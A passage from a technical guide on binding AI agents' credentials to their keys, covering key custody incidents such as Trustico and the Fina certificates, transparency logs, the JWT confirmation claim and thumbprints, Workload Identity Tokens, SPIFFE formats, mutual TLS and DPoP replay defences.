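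In May 2020, Adriano Santoni pointed out on the Forum's mailing list that the Forum's rules still seemed to allow what Mozilla prohibited. Representatives of Google and Apple supported a change, and Google's Ryan Sleevi drafted one the next day. Someone then asked whether an authority would break the rule if it supplied the key generator its customers ran. Sleevi (2020), in *Subscriber key pair generation by the CA*, answered that it would not if the software generated the key on the customer's machine. But if the software got the key pair from the authority's web service, the authority would have generated it.

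By this test, AgentValet generates its customers' keys, and so does Elydora AgentAuth by default. The Forum's rule covers only certificates for web servers, so it doesn't bind them, but the reasons behind it apply to agents too. An operator who generates a key locally must still place some trust in the issuer's software, which could secretly send the key away. But the operator can inspect the program and watch its network traffic, whereas no outsider can check what a company has deleted from its servers.

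The CA/Browser Forum requires certificate authorities to test each public key for known weaknesses, which addresses the argument that issuers should generate keys because customers sometimes generate weak ones. For example, an RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and Fermat's factorization method finds them quickly if they are too close together. To factor 8051, take the next square above it, 90² = 8100. The difference is 49, or 7², so the primes are 90 − 7 = 83 and 90 + 7 = 97. Authorities must reject any key that 100 rounds of this method would break, and they can run the test without the private key.

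### Trustico

The best-known case of a company keeping its customers' private keys came to light in February 2018. Trustico had resold website certificates under brands such as Symantec and GeoTrust, which by then belonged to the certificate authority DigiCert. *How do you handle mass revocation requests?* (Rowley, 2018) gives DigiCert's account. On 2 February, Trustico asked DigiCert to revoke all the certificates ordered through Trustico, about 50,000. DigiCert refused to do so without the customers' confirmation or evidence that the keys were compromised. On 27 February, DigiCert received a file with the private keys for about 23,000 certificates.

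DigiCert (2018) said that Trustico's chief executive had emailed about 20,000 private keys. The CA/Browser Forum's rules required DigiCert to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours. Trustico's system for automatically replacing its customers' certificates failed that day.

Trustico had the keys because its website offered to generate them during the order. A customer who had bought thousands of certificates wrote in the same discussion that this had once been the default. A reader's comment on *E-Mailing Private HTTPS Keys* (Schneier, 2018) quotes Trustico's statement that it kept the keys in "cold storage", which normally means offline, so that it could revoke certificates.

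Trustico's Zane Lucas denied that anyone had compromised the keys and said the company wanted the certificates revoked because it no longer trusted Symantec. Wayne Thayer of Mozilla asked whether the keys counted as compromised while Trustico held them, since its customers might have agreed to the storage. Alex Gaynor answered that emailing the keys had compromised them either way.

Today's ban on key generation applies to certificate authorities, so it would not have stopped Trustico, which was a reseller. The rule against archiving keys without permission was already in force. Ryan Hurst, another participant, found nothing in Trustico's terms that gave it permission to archive keys, but doubted that an audit would catch such a violation. A site whose key Trustico had stored looked the same from the outside as any other, and the copies were discovered only because Trustico sent them to someone.

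Rowley then had to convince the public that the keys were real without publishing them. At another participant's suggestion, he used ten of them to sign PKCS #10 certificate requests with "Proof of key compromise" in the name field. The signatures were valid even though he had no connection to the websites. A proof of possession shows that the signer has the key but can't rule out that someone else has it too.

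### Naming a different key

An issuer can impersonate an agent without having the agent's private key. It can generate a new key pair and sign a credential stating that the new public key belongs to the invoice agent. The payments service trusts the issuer, so it accepts the credential and any signatures made with the new key.

Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how an issuer, apparently by accident, created the means to impersonate a service. Cloudflare, an internet company, runs a public DNS service at that address. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for the address without permission. Fina said that the certificates were for internal tests and that it had destroyed their private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. An attacker with one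 of the keys would also have had to intercept traffic from a device that trusted Fina. Windows devices did by default, but Apple and Android devices did not. Cloudflare found no evidence of such an attack. Cloudflare's careful handling of its own private key offered no protection because Fina could issue the certificates without it.

Companies therefore still have to trust the issuer a good deal under the ban on custody, but the ban makes fraud easier to prove. A false credential carries the issuer's signature and names a key that the company never had, whereas an order signed with a copy of the real key would look genuine. To use the false credential as evidence, the payments service has to keep it, and the company needs a record of its own keys. The issuer could still claim that the company had registered a second key and forgotten about it. One remedy is to require the agent's current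 key to sign each request for a new key, so that a key added without that signature is easy to identify.

Transparency logs help people find false credentials in the first place. A transparency log is a public list of certificates to which anyone can add but from which nobody should be able to delete. The system works as follows:

1. The issuer sends each certificate to several logs, which independent organizations run.
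2. Each log returns a signed timestamp as a promise to publish the certificate.
3. Browsers refuse certificates that don't come with timestamps from at least two logs.
4. Website owners search the logs for their own names and raise the alarm if they find a certificate they didn't request.

The logs followed a 2011 break-in at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar, where attackers used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. They exposed Fina's certificates, but only in September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first one. Cloudflare runs a service to detect such certificates, but it failed to send alerts for those that name an IP address, and the company misrouted the first two reports from outsiders. Discovery also depended on luck, because most DNS software, unlike browsers, doesn't require timestamps from the logs, so the certificates would have worked there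 even if Fina had left them out of the logs.

An agent issuer could publish its credentials in the same way, and the company could watch for entries about its invoice agent. Ten agents that each get a new credential every hour would add 87,600 entries a year to the log, so it would be more practical to log each new key and have relying parties accept only credentials for logged keys. A false credential that lasts an hour would probably expire before anyone noticed it, but the log entry would remain as evidence.

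Pinning can prevent the fraud. The payments service stores the thumbprint of the agent's public key, ideally obtained directly from the company, and rejects any other key even if the issuer vouches for it. But replacing the agent's key is difficult. If the issuer can change the stored thumbprint, it can substitute its own key again. If the change must be signed with the old key, an agent that has lost that key is locked out. And if the company starts new agents every day, the service would have to pin a long-lived company key that signs the agents' keys.

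Some services tie an agent's identifier to its key. Elydora AgentAuth, for example, derives the identifier from the agent's public key, so a different key produces a different identifier. In Clawdentity the identifier doesn't depend on the key, so the service could sign a token with the same identifier and a different key. Issuing a new token normally revokes the old one, which might alert the operator, but a dishonest service could skip the revocation.

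A pinned key protects the agent only if the relying party asks for a signature. Websites receive Elydora AgentAuth's credentials as bearer tokens and can check their validity by asking the service. The service could therefore sign a credential containing the agent's real identifier and public key, then use it without the agent's private key.

### When it makes sense to let someone else keep the key

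An agent's own machine is often a poor place for a key. Clawdentity's file permissions don't keep out a malicious program that runs under the agent's own user account, as the Nx malware ran under developers' accounts. Issuers tend to have better equipment. The CA/Browser Forum, for example, requires certificate authorities to keep their own signing keys in certified hardware. In the thefts described earlier, the attackers took credentials from the programs and machines that used them, and none of the thefts depended on breaking into an issuer's key store. An operator who would otherwise keep the key in an ordinary file is probably safer with a good key service.

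This is an argument for a key service, which need not be the issuer. Separating the two means that two companies could impersonate the agent, but an issuer that cheats then has to name a different key, which a log or a pin can expose. A company that does both jobs can use the agent's real key without leaving a trace.

Trustico said it kept keys for revocation, but an issuer can revoke a credential without the private key. AgentValet, for instance, checks on every request whether the agent's status is still active. A key service can refuse to sign, which is more powerful than revocation. Refusal blocks requests that need a fresh signature, even at relying parties that never check for revocations, as long as no other copy of the key exists.

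Recovery matters less for keys that only sign, because a lost key can be replaced. An AgentValet customer who loses an agent's key deletes the agent and registers a new one. Anyone can still check old signatures with the old public key. Replacing the key takes more work where the agent's identifier comes from it, since the agent is then unknown to every website. Losing a decryption key is much worse because nobody can read the old messages. This may be why Mozilla's *CA/Forbidden or Problematic Practices* still lets authorities generate keys for email certificates, though it requires them to protect the delivery. However, the operator can back up a decryption key without involving the issuer.

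Some agents have nowhere safe to store a key. An agent that runs for a minute in a temporary environment can generate a key in memory and discard it at the end, but it then needs new evidence of its identity each time it starts. If another company hosts the agent, that company can usually read the agent's memory and change its code, so letting the host keep the key adds little risk. Rowley similarly said there would have been nothing wrong with Trustico having websites' keys if it had hosted the sites. A hosting company needs the key to run the site, but an issuer can sign credentials without it.

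## How does a token say which key it belongs to?

Once the invoice agent has proved that it holds its private key, the issuer has to record the matching public key in the token. In a JSON Web Token, the public key goes in the confirmation claim, a field called `cnf`. The payments service reads this field and accepts the token only if the sender proves that it holds the matching private key. A service that doesn't recognize the field will usually ignore it and accept the token from anyone who has a copy.

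### The confirmation claim

Jones and colleagues defined the claim in a 2016 standard known by its number, RFC 7800. The invoice agent's token from earlier might look like this with a confirmation claim added:

```
{ "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "invoice-agent",
  "aud": "payments-service",
  "exp": 1796464800,
  "cnf": { "jwk": {
    "kty": "EC",
    "crv": "P-256",
    "x": "l8tFrhx-34tV3hRICRDY9zCkDlpBhF42UQUfWVAWBFs",
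    "y": "9VE4jf_Ok_o64zbTTlcuNJajHmt6v9TDVrU0CdvGRDA" } } }
```

The `jwk` member holds a JSON Web Key (JWK), a key written in JSON. This one is a public key, a point on the elliptic curve P-256 with coordinates x and y.

By including the claim, the issuer asserts that the presenter of the token holds the matching private key and that the recipient can confirm this cryptographically. The presenter is normally the party that `sub` names, or the issuer if there is no `sub`. The payments service verifies possession itself by asking for a proof, but it has to trust the issuer about which key belongs to the invoice agent.

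A `cnf` claim can represent only one key, so it is clear which key the proof must match. An application that needs a second key in the same token must put it in a different claim.

RFC 7800 has four members for identifying the key, and the IETF later added two that contain a hash. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* defines `jkt` for DPoP, a protocol in which the agent sends a signed proof with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* defines `x5t#S256` for connections in which both sides present certificates.

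| Member | What it contains | How the relying party gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| `jwk` | The public key | Reads it from the token |
| `jwe` | A shared secret key, encrypted for the relying party | Decrypts it |
| `kid` | A name for the key | Looks it up in a list it already has |
| `jku` | The web address of a set of public keys | Downloads the set, and uses `kid` to choose if there are several |
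| `jkt` | A hash of the public key | Takes the key from the proof and compares the hash |
| `x5t#S256` | A hash of a certificate | Takes the certificate from the connection and compares the hash |

The `jwe` member brings back the problem of custody. Either the agent or the issuer generates the secret key and sends it to the other, so the issuer always knows it and can impersonate the agent. The payments service knows it too, so a message authenticated with the key can't prove to anyone else that the agent sent it.

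With `jku`, whoever controls the web address can replace the agent's key without invalidating the issuer's signature on the token. Jones and colleagues therefore require the relying party to download the keys over an encrypted connection and verify the server's identity. This stops an attacker on the network from replacing the key, but an attacker who has broken into the server can still do so.

### Computing a thumbprint

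A key thumbprint is useful only if everyone who computes it gets the same result. This takes some care because programs can write the same JSON in different ways, with the fields in another order or with extra spaces. Jones and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Key (JWK) Thumbprint*, set out a fixed procedure, which is also known as RFC 7638:

1. Keep only the fields that this type of key requires. For a key on P-256 these are `crv`, `kty`, `x` and `y`.
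2. Sort the fields by name and write them without spaces or line breaks.
3. Hash the resulting text. For `jkt` the hash function must be SHA-256, which always produces 32 bytes.

For the invoice agent's key, the text to hash is 126 characters long:

```
{"crv":"P-256","kty":"EC","x":"l8tFrhx-34tV3hRICRDY9zCkDlpBhF42UQUfWVAWBFs","y":"9VE4jf_Ok_o64zbTTlcuNJajHmt6v9TDVrU0CdvGRDA"}
```

The key comes from the examples in the IETF's DPoP standard, which also gives its thumbprint. Written in base64url, an encoding that uses only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, the 32 bytes become 43 characters. The issuer can put them in the token in place of the key:

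```
"cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCORZNYy-DWpqq30jZyJGHTN0d2HglBV3uiguA4I" }
```

The procedure leaves out optional fields, such as a label or the intended algorithm, because one system might include them and another might not. It also leaves out the private part of a private key, so the agent gets the same thumbprint from its private key as the payments service gets from the public one. Programmers can easily put the fields in the wrong order, since JavaScript's standard function for writing JSON doesn't sort them.

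### Embedding the key or naming its hash

A thumbprint saves a lot of space for some keys and almost none for others. The modulus of a 2048-bit RSA public key takes 342 characters in base64url, compared with 43 for the thumbprint. The two coordinates of a P-256 key take 86. An Ed25519 public key is 32 bytes long, so it takes 43 characters, the same as its thumbprint.

If the token contains the whole key, the payments service can check a proof immediately. If it contains only a hash of the key, the agent must also send the key, and the service must check that it matches the hash. If the service checks only the proof's signature and skips this comparison, a thief with a stolen token could generate a new key pair, sign a proof with the new private key and send the new public key along. The signature would be valid, so the service would accept the proof. Embedding the whole key makes this mistake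 less likely because the service needs the key from the token to check the signature.

The `x5t#S256` member is a hash of the entire certificate, including its dates. When the agent renews its certificate, the new one no longer matches the token, even if the key is the same, so the agent has to request a new token. The `jkt` member is a hash of only the key, so it stays valid for as long as the agent keeps that key.

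Thumbprints are good for recognizing a known key but unreliable for blocking one. Suppose an issuer keeps a list of stolen RSA keys by thumbprint, and a thief has the private key for a listed public key with modulus n. The thief submits a public key with modulus 3n, which has a different thumbprint. A signature s is valid for a message m if sᵉ leaves the remainder m after division by n. Dividing by 3n instead leaves m, m + n or m + 2n. As Jones and Sakimura point out, the altered key therefore still works about one time in three, and the thief can try again when it fails.

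### A Workload Identity Token, field by field

Campbell, Salowey and colleagues (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Credentials*, define a token whose main purpose is to tie a program's name to its key. The document is an IETF draft, and its latest version dates from 30 October 2026. A workload is a running program, and Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, propose treating AI agents as workloads and giving them these credentials. Campbell and colleagues print an example of a Workload Identity Token, or WIT, with three fields in the header and five in the payload:

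| Field | Value | Meaning in this token |
|---|---|---|
| `alg` (header) | `ES256` | The issuer signed the token with ES256, a signature scheme that uses P-256 |
| `kid` (header) | `June 5` | This is the issuer's name for its own signing key |
| `typ` (header) | `wit+jwt` | The token is a WIT and not some other kind of JWT |
| `sub` | `wimse://example.com/specific-workload` | The program is `specific-workload` in the trust domain `example.com` |
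| `cnf` | A `jwk` with the key `1CXXvflN_LVVsIsYXsUvB03JmlGWeCHqQVuouCF92bg` | This is the program's Ed25519 public key, and its proofs must use Ed25519 |
| `iat` | `1745508910` | The issuer made the token at 15:35:10 UTC on 24 April 2025 |
| `exp` | `1745512510` | The token expires at 16:35:10 UTC on the same day |
| `jti` | `x-_1CTL2cca3CSE4cwb_l` | This is the token's own serial number, useful in logs |

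The lifetime is 1745512510 − 1745508910 = 3,600 seconds, or one hour. A trust domain is a group of programs whose identities the same organization manages.

The issuer signs the token with its P-256 key, and the program signs its proofs with its Ed25519 key, which uses a different algorithm. The issuer specifies the program's algorithm in the signed token, so a sender can't switch to another one. The draft also forbids algorithms that use a shared secret.

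The example has no `aud` field because the program names the recipient in each proof. The program can therefore use the same token for requests to many services. The example also omits the `iss` field, which names the issuer. The draft recommends including it for audits, but the payments service doesn't need it to check the token.

### What the relying party checks

Suppose the invoice agent sends the payments service a WIT and a proof with a request. The service checks them as follows:

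1. It makes sure that the token is a single well-formed JWT and reads the identifier in `sub`.
2. It takes the trust domain from the identifier and looks up the issuer keys that its operator has configured for that domain.
3. It checks that the token's type is `wit+jwt`.
4. It selects the issuer key that `kid` names and verifies the issuer's signature with it.
5. It checks that the token has not expired.
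6. It checks that `cnf` contains a public key and the algorithm for proofs.
7. It verifies the proof with that key and algorithm, and checks that the proof is recent and names the payments service as the recipient.
8. It decides whether this particular program may do what the request asks.

In step 2 the service relies on a name it has not yet verified. This is safe because the name only selects from a list of keys the service already trusts. If a forger writes `example.com` in the token, the service uses the keys for that domain, so the forged signature fails in step 4.

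In step 7, the service has to compare the recipient's name with its own settings, not with the address in the request, which a proxy may have rewritten. Step 8 matters because the earlier checks would also succeed for any other program in the same trust domain. For example, the company's lunch-ordering agent can have a valid token and proof, but it shouldn't be able to pay invoices.

A service could instead fetch the issuer's key from an address inside the token. Many JWTs have a web address in `iss`, and login servers often publish their public keys there, so this saves the operator some configuration. However, it lets anyone act as an issuer. An attacker could set up a login server and issue a token with that server's address in `iss`, the invoice agent's name in `sub` and the attacker's own public key in `cnf`. The service would download the signing key from the attacker's server, find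 the token's signature valid and accept the attacker's proof. Proof of possession doesn't prevent this, because the attacker possesses the key that the token names.

Campbell and colleagues therefore require operators to link each trust domain to its issuers in advance, through a separate secure channel. The October 2026 version omits the earlier text on distributing keys through `iss`.

### SPIFFE's key-bound and bearer formats

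SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a set of open standards for giving programs identities. Two of its three credential formats are key-bound: the X509-SVID, which is a certificate, and the WIT-SVID, which is a stricter version of the Workload Identity Token. The third, the JWT-SVID, is an ordinary bearer token.

| | X509-SVID | WIT-SVID | JWT-SVID |
|---|---|---|---|
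| Contains the program's public key | Yes | Yes, in `cnf` | No |
| How the program presents it | While setting up an encrypted connection | With a proof for a request | As a bearer token |
| Where the program or issuer names the recipient | In the connection set-up | In the proof; `aud` is forbidden | In `aud`, which is required |
| Use of a stolen copy without the key | None | None, where services check the proof | Access to every service in `aud` until it expires |

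The JWT-SVID needs an audience because any service that receives it can pass it on. Suppose the invoice agent sends an archive service a JWT-SVID that lists both the archive and the payments service as audiences. The archive, or someone who has broken into it, can send the same token to the payments service and pay bills as the agent. SPIFFE therefore strongly recommends a single audience per token. An archive that received a WIT-SVID couldn't reuse it this way, because the agent's proof would name the archive as recipient and the archive doesn't have the agent's key to make another proof.

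Kasselman and colleagues require a cryptographic binding between an agent's credentials and its identifier, but they also list the JWT-SVID as an option. The issuer's signature on a JWT-SVID protects the agent's name, but nothing in the token identifies who is sending it. They reject static API keys for agents partly because they are bearer credentials. The same objection applies to JWT-SVIDs, though less strongly because these expire soon and name the agent. An operator who wants key binding has to choose the certificate or the WIT, and the certificate has much broader software support. SPIFFE's implementation of the WIT was still in beta in October 2026.

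A program that accepts WITs will accept a WIT-SVID, but a program that expects a WIT-SVID may reject other WITs. The token shown in the IETF draft would fail as a WIT-SVID because SPIFFE requires a SPIFFE ID in `sub` and doesn't include Ed25519 in its list of algorithms.

### When a relying party ignores the claim

The most serious weakness of the confirmation claim (`cnf`) is that a relying party can ignore it without noticing. Services that receive JWTs must generally skip claims they don't understand, so that issuers can add new ones without breaking older services. Jones and colleagues apply the same rule to the members inside `cnf`, except those the application specifically requires. They warn that a recipient might not understand `cnf` at all, and leave it to each application to make sure that its services do.

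Suppose a thief finds the invoice agent's token in a log file, and both the payments service and an older reporting service accept tokens from the same issuer. The payments service requires proof of possession, so it rejects the thief's request. The reporting service checks only the issuer's signature and the expiry time, so it accepts the token and returns the company's payment records. Jones and colleagues recommend restricting a token's audience, meaning the services it is intended for, as well as requiring proof of possession. If this token had been restricted to the payments service, an audience check by the reporting service would have stopped the thief.

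A service that supports key binding can fail in a similar way. For example, a program written for certificates might look in `cnf` for `x5t#S256`, find only `jkt`, ignore it as the rule requires, and skip the key check. It is safer to reject any token with a `cnf` claim whose key the service can't check. RFC 7800 permits this, since an application may require its services to understand particular members.

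Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-49755* describes this kind of mistake in Duende IdentityServer, a framework for building login servers. The component that protected local interfaces didn't properly check `cnf` in DPoP tokens, so an attacker with a leaked token could use it there without the private key. The flaw affected only servers whose developers used this component to protect interfaces they had added, and version 7.0.8 fixed it.

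Some access tokens are random strings with no readable claims. To validate one, the relying party sends it to the issuer, whose response includes the same `cnf` information. The issuer doesn't see the agent's proof, so the relying party still has to check it. If the relying party checks only that the token is active, it is treating the token as a bearer token.

SPIFFE's designers tried to make older software reject a WIT-SVID instead of accepting it without a proof. They used several measures:

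- The program must not send the token in the `Authorization` header, where services look for bearer tokens. The IETF draft defines a separate header for it.
- The token has no `aud` field, and a correct JWT-SVID checker rejects tokens without one.
- The issuer publishes its WIT signing keys under a separate label, so software that looks for JWT-SVID keys doesn't find them.
- If the token has an `iss` field, it should not be an address at which general login software can find the issuer's keys.

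These measures are more robust than adding a claim, because old software ignores an unfamiliar field but stops when something it needs is missing. They still depend on the checks the old software does. A service that doesn't check the audience and trusts every key the issuer publishes could accept a stolen WIT if a thief put it in the usual header.

### Services that accept both kinds of token

Few companies can switch every agent and service to key-bound tokens on the same day. During the change, a service may have to accept bearer tokens from older agents and key-bound tokens from newer ones. The DPoP standard has a rule for this situation. If a service supports both, it must reject a key-bound token that arrives as a bearer token. Otherwise a thief could take the invoice agent's token, leave out the proof and label the token as a bearer token. In outline, the service should decide like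 this:

```
if the token has a cnf claim:
    require a proof that matches it
else if this caller may still use bearer tokens:
    accept the token
else:
    reject it
```

The decision has to depend on the token, which the issuer signed, and not on the way the sender presents it.

The IETF expects services that don't support DPoP to treat a DPoP token as a bearer token, and it allows agents to send the token that way, so that companies can upgrade their services one at a time. Until a company upgrades a service, a thief can use a stolen token there if the service is in the token's audience.

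The `Workload-Identity-Token` header lets an agent send a WIT alongside an old bearer token. A service can then stop accepting bearer tokens from each agent once that agent supports WITs. However, a thief with an old bearer token would leave out the WIT, and the service has to choose which token to use before it knows who is calling. Campbell and colleagues therefore advise the service to check its choice again after authentication. If the bearer token belongs to the invoice agent, and that agent is supposed to use WITs, the service should refuse the request.

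With certificate-bound tokens, a service has to ask for the agent's certificate while setting up the connection, before it receives the token, so it can't use the token to decide whether to ask. The IETF expects many companies to use separate addresses for connections with and without client certificates. A thief would try the address that doesn't ask for a certificate, so the service there has to reject tokens with an `x5t#S256` member. If an agent that registered for certificate-bound tokens connects to the issuer without its certificate, the standard lets the issuer either return an error or issue an unbound token. An error is safer because an operator is more likely to notice it.

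### Tracking an agent by its key

A public key contains no secret, but it is unique, so anyone who sees it can recognize it again. If the invoice agent uses the same key with the payments service and three suppliers, those four parties can compare records and tell that they are dealing with the same agent. A thumbprint doesn't prevent this, because the same key always has the same thumbprint. Jones and colleagues recommend using a different key with each party.

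Separate keys help only if nothing else in the token identifies the agent. A WIT contains the program's full identifier, so services that receive it can use that identifier to match their records. This is harmless for a company's invoice agent, which is supposed to be identifiable. It matters more for an agent that works for one person, because the key or identifier reveals which services that person uses. Certificates can also reveal this to outsiders, because TLS versions before 1.3 send the client's certificate unencrypted.

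Campbell and colleagues recommend a new key for each new token, unless hardware or something comparable protects the old one well. Changing keys often makes tracking by key harder, but a service that has pinned the old key would reject each new one. An agent could keep one key for services that pin it and use new keys everywhere else.

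## How does an agent prove possession when it makes a request?

The invoice agent proves possession by signing fresh data with its private key, either once, when it connects to the payments service, or with every request. The main ways to do this are mutual TLS, DPoP, the Workload Proof Token and HTTP Message Signatures. All of them prevent a thief who has only the token from using it. They differ mainly in how much of the request the signature covers, and therefore in what someone who can read or alter the traffic could still do.

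Suppose the agent wants to pay a bill and sends this request:

```
POST /payments?priority=normal HTTP/1.1
Host: payments.example.com
Content-Type: application/json

{ "invoice": "4711", "payee": "Northside Paper", "amount": 1200 }
```

The request uses HTTP, the protocol behind websites and most online services. Its first line contains the method, the path and the query, which starts with a question mark. Methods include GET, which only reads data, and POST, which submits it. The headers come next, followed by a blank line and the body. Tokens and proofs are usually sent in headers.

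TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses, hides the tokens and proofs in a request from eavesdroppers on the network. However, many companies put their services behind a gateway that decrypts each request, inspects it and forwards it over a second connection. The gateway handles tokens and proofs in plain text and may write them to a log. An attacker who has broken into the gateway can read them and can change requests before they are forwarded.

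### Mutual TLS

In an ordinary TLS connection, only the service proves its identity. In mutual TLS the agent does so as well, and RFC 8705, the IETF's standard for certificate-bound tokens, ties the access token to the agent's certificate. The payment then works as follows:

1. The agent and the service exchange random values and temporary public keys, from which both compute the same encryption keys.
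2. The service sends its certificate and a signature, and the agent checks them.
3. The agent sends its own certificate and signs a hash of the messages so far.
4. The service verifies this signature with the public key in the certificate, and checks that an authority it trusts issued the certificate.
5. The agent sends the payment request and its access token over the encrypted connection.
6. The service hashes the certificate and checks that the result matches the hash in the token's `cnf` claim.

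The agent's signature covers a random value that the service generates for each connection, so an attacker can't reuse a signature from an earlier one. The signature also covers the connection's temporary keys, so an attacker between the agent and the service can't pass it on to the service over a separate connection. Once the connection is open, TLS detects any change to the encrypted data. One signature therefore protects every request the agent sends over that connection, including the request body.

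This protection ends where the TLS connection ends. If the payments company has a gateway, the agent proves possession to the gateway, which can't repeat the proof to the service behind it. Gateways often pass on the certificate's details in a header, which the service has to accept without proof. A compromised gateway could then alter the payee, or send further payments with the agent's token. If outsiders can reach the service without going through the gateway, they can forge the header.

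Kasselman and colleagues recommend mutual TLS for agents in a service mesh, which is software that manages the connections between a company's own programs. They recommend putting the proof in the request when gateways, load balancers or some cloud platforms end the TLS connection. An agent that has only a Workload Identity Token (WIT) can't use mutual TLS, for which Campbell and colleagues define a separate certificate.

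### DPoP

With DPoP, also known as RFC 9449, the agent puts a signed proof in a header of each request. The IETF designed it for programs that can't easily use client certificates, such as applications that run in a web browser. The proof is a JWT that the agent signs itself. For the payment, its header and payload might look like this:

```
{ "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": { the agent's public key } }

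{ "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://payments.example.com/payments",
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "jti": "e1j3V_bKic8-LAEB",
  "ath": "fUHyO2r2Z3DZ53EsNrWBb0xWXoaNy59IiKCAqksmQEo",
  "nonce": "eyJ7S_zG.eyJH0-Z.HX4w-7v" }
```

The header has the same fields as the OpenID proof used at issuance. Each field in the payload prevents a different misuse of the proof:

| Field | Content | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
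| `htm` | The HTTP method | Making a payment with a proof meant for reading a list of payments |
| `htu` | The address, without the query | Using the proof at another service |
| `iat` | The time at which the agent made the proof | Using the proof much later |
| `jti` | A unique identifier, for example 96 random bits | Using the proof twice, if the service remembers identifiers |
| `ath` | A SHA-256 hash of the access token | Using the proof with another token |
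| `nonce` | The service's latest challenge, if it sends any | Signing proofs long in advance |

The `ath` field matters when an agent has several tokens bound to the same key. Suppose the invoice agent has one token for each of two subsidiaries, and a thief has copied both tokens and a proof made for the first subsidiary. Without `ath`, the thief could use that proof with the second subsidiary's token and pay from the wrong account.

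The agent needs a bound token before it can pay anything, and it gets one like this:

1. The agent sends a token request to the login server with a DPoP proof. This proof names the login server's address and has no `ath` field, because there is no access token yet.
2. The login server checks the proof and computes the thumbprint of the public key in its header.
3. It puts the thumbprint in the new token's `cnf` claim and returns the token with the type `DPoP`.
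4. The agent checks the type. If it is `Bearer`, the login server has not bound the token, and an agent that needs the protection must discard it.

A company can register an agent as always using DPoP, and the login server must then refuse any token request it makes without a proof. If a person approves the agent's access in a browser, the agent can send its key thumbprint at the start. The login server gives the agent a one-time code that works only with the same key, so a thief who finds the code in a log can't exchange it for a token.

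Refresh tokens are a weak point. The IETF's DPoP standard binds them to the DPoP key only for programs that have no credentials at the issuer, such as most phone apps. The invoice agent runs on a server and logs in to the issuer, which accepts the refresh token only from that agent. The IETF considers this sufficient, and more flexible because the agent can change its key and keep the refresh token. But if the agent logs in with a plain secret, a thief who copies both the secret and the refresh token can generate a new key pair and request access tokens bound to it. Attackers like those in the Drift theft, who took refresh tokens from a company's cloud storage, might find the secret in the same place. The agent can prevent this by signing its logins to the issuer with a well-protected key.

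To make the payment, the agent sends the access token in the `Authorization` header, labelled `DPoP` instead of `Bearer`, and the proof in a header of its own. The payments service checks the following:

1. There is exactly one proof, it has the right type and it contains every required field.
2. The algorithm is an acceptable public-key signature algorithm, and the signature matches the public key in the proof.
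3. The proof doesn't contain a private key.
4. The method and address match the request.
5. The proof is recent and contains the current challenge, if the service uses challenges.
6. The `ath` field matches the access token.
7. The public key's thumbprint matches the one in the token.

The service must also check the token itself, including its expiry time and permissions. A valid proof doesn't grant permissions or identify the program that sent it. Identifying the program requires a separate credential, such as one from SPIFFE, as Ping Identity's *Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) in the AuthPlayground* explains.

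### How the service sends a challenge

DPoP doesn't require the service to send a challenge, and the agent doesn't ask for one in advance. A service that uses challenges refuses the first request and includes a challenge in its reply:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: DPoP error="use_dpop_nonce"
DPoP-Nonce: eyJ7S_zG.eyJH0-Z.HX4w-7v
```

The agent copies the challenge into the `nonce` field of a new proof and resends the payment request. It keeps using this challenge until the service supplies another. The service can include the next challenge in a successful reply, so only the first request needs an extra round trip. The login server issues its own challenges, which the agent must keep separate from those of the payments service.

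An agent can safely reuse a challenge as long as the service also rejects repeated `jti` values. Once the service has given the agent a challenge, it must reject proofs without one. Otherwise an attacker could leave the challenge out.

As at issuance, the challenge can contain the time from the service's own clock, in case the agent's clock is wrong. An attacker could predict the time, so the service also has to include something the attacker can't guess, such as a check value computed with a secret key. Servers that share this key can then recognize each other's challenges without keeping a common list of them.

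### Replaying a captured proof

Suppose the payments service accepts a proof for 60 seconds after its `iat` time and doesn't use challenges. The agent signs a proof at 09:00:00 and pays its bill. A thief who can read the gateway's log copies the access token and the proof, and sends them with a request to pay the thief's account.

| Time | Request | Without a store of identifiers | With a store |
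|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | The agent's payment | Accepted | Accepted, and the service stores the `jti` |
| 09:00:20 | The thief's first payment | Accepted | Rejected as a repeat |
| 09:00:59 | The thief's last attempt within the minute | Accepted | Rejected as a repeat |
| 09:01:01 | A later attempt | Rejected as too old | Rejected as too old |

If the server keeps no record of used proofs, a thief who sends ten requests a second from 09:00:20 to 09:01:00 can make 400 payments with one proof. Each payment can have a different payee and amount, because the proof doesn't cover the request body. The thief can't use the proof at another address or with another HTTP method.

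The store can be small. A service that receives 200 requests a second has to keep 200 × 60 = 12,000 identifiers. Storing a 32-byte hash of each takes 384 kilobytes and stops an attacker from filling the service's memory with very long identifiers. If the service also accepts proofs dated up to 30 seconds in the future, to allow for fast clocks, it has to keep some identifiers for 90 seconds.

Sharing the store between servers is harder. If three servers handle payments and each has its own store, the thief can use the proof once on each of the two servers that haven't received it. A shared store prevents this but adds a lookup to every request, and the service's operators have to decide what happens when the store is unavailable. The IETF acknowledges that strict checking is not always feasible, so it requires a short acceptance period but leaves the store optional.

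A store of used identifiers can't stop an attacker who uses the proof first. A compromised gateway could hold back the agent's request, change the account number and forward the altered version. The service has no record of the proof's identifier, so it accepts the payment.

Rejecting repeated proofs doesn't prevent accidental double payments. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through. The IETF recommends a new proof for each retry, because the service may reject the old one. But a new proof makes the retry look like a new request, so the service should check the invoice number and refuse to pay the same invoice twice. This check would also stop a thief from repeating the original payment, but not from making up new invoice numbers.

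### Proofs made in advance

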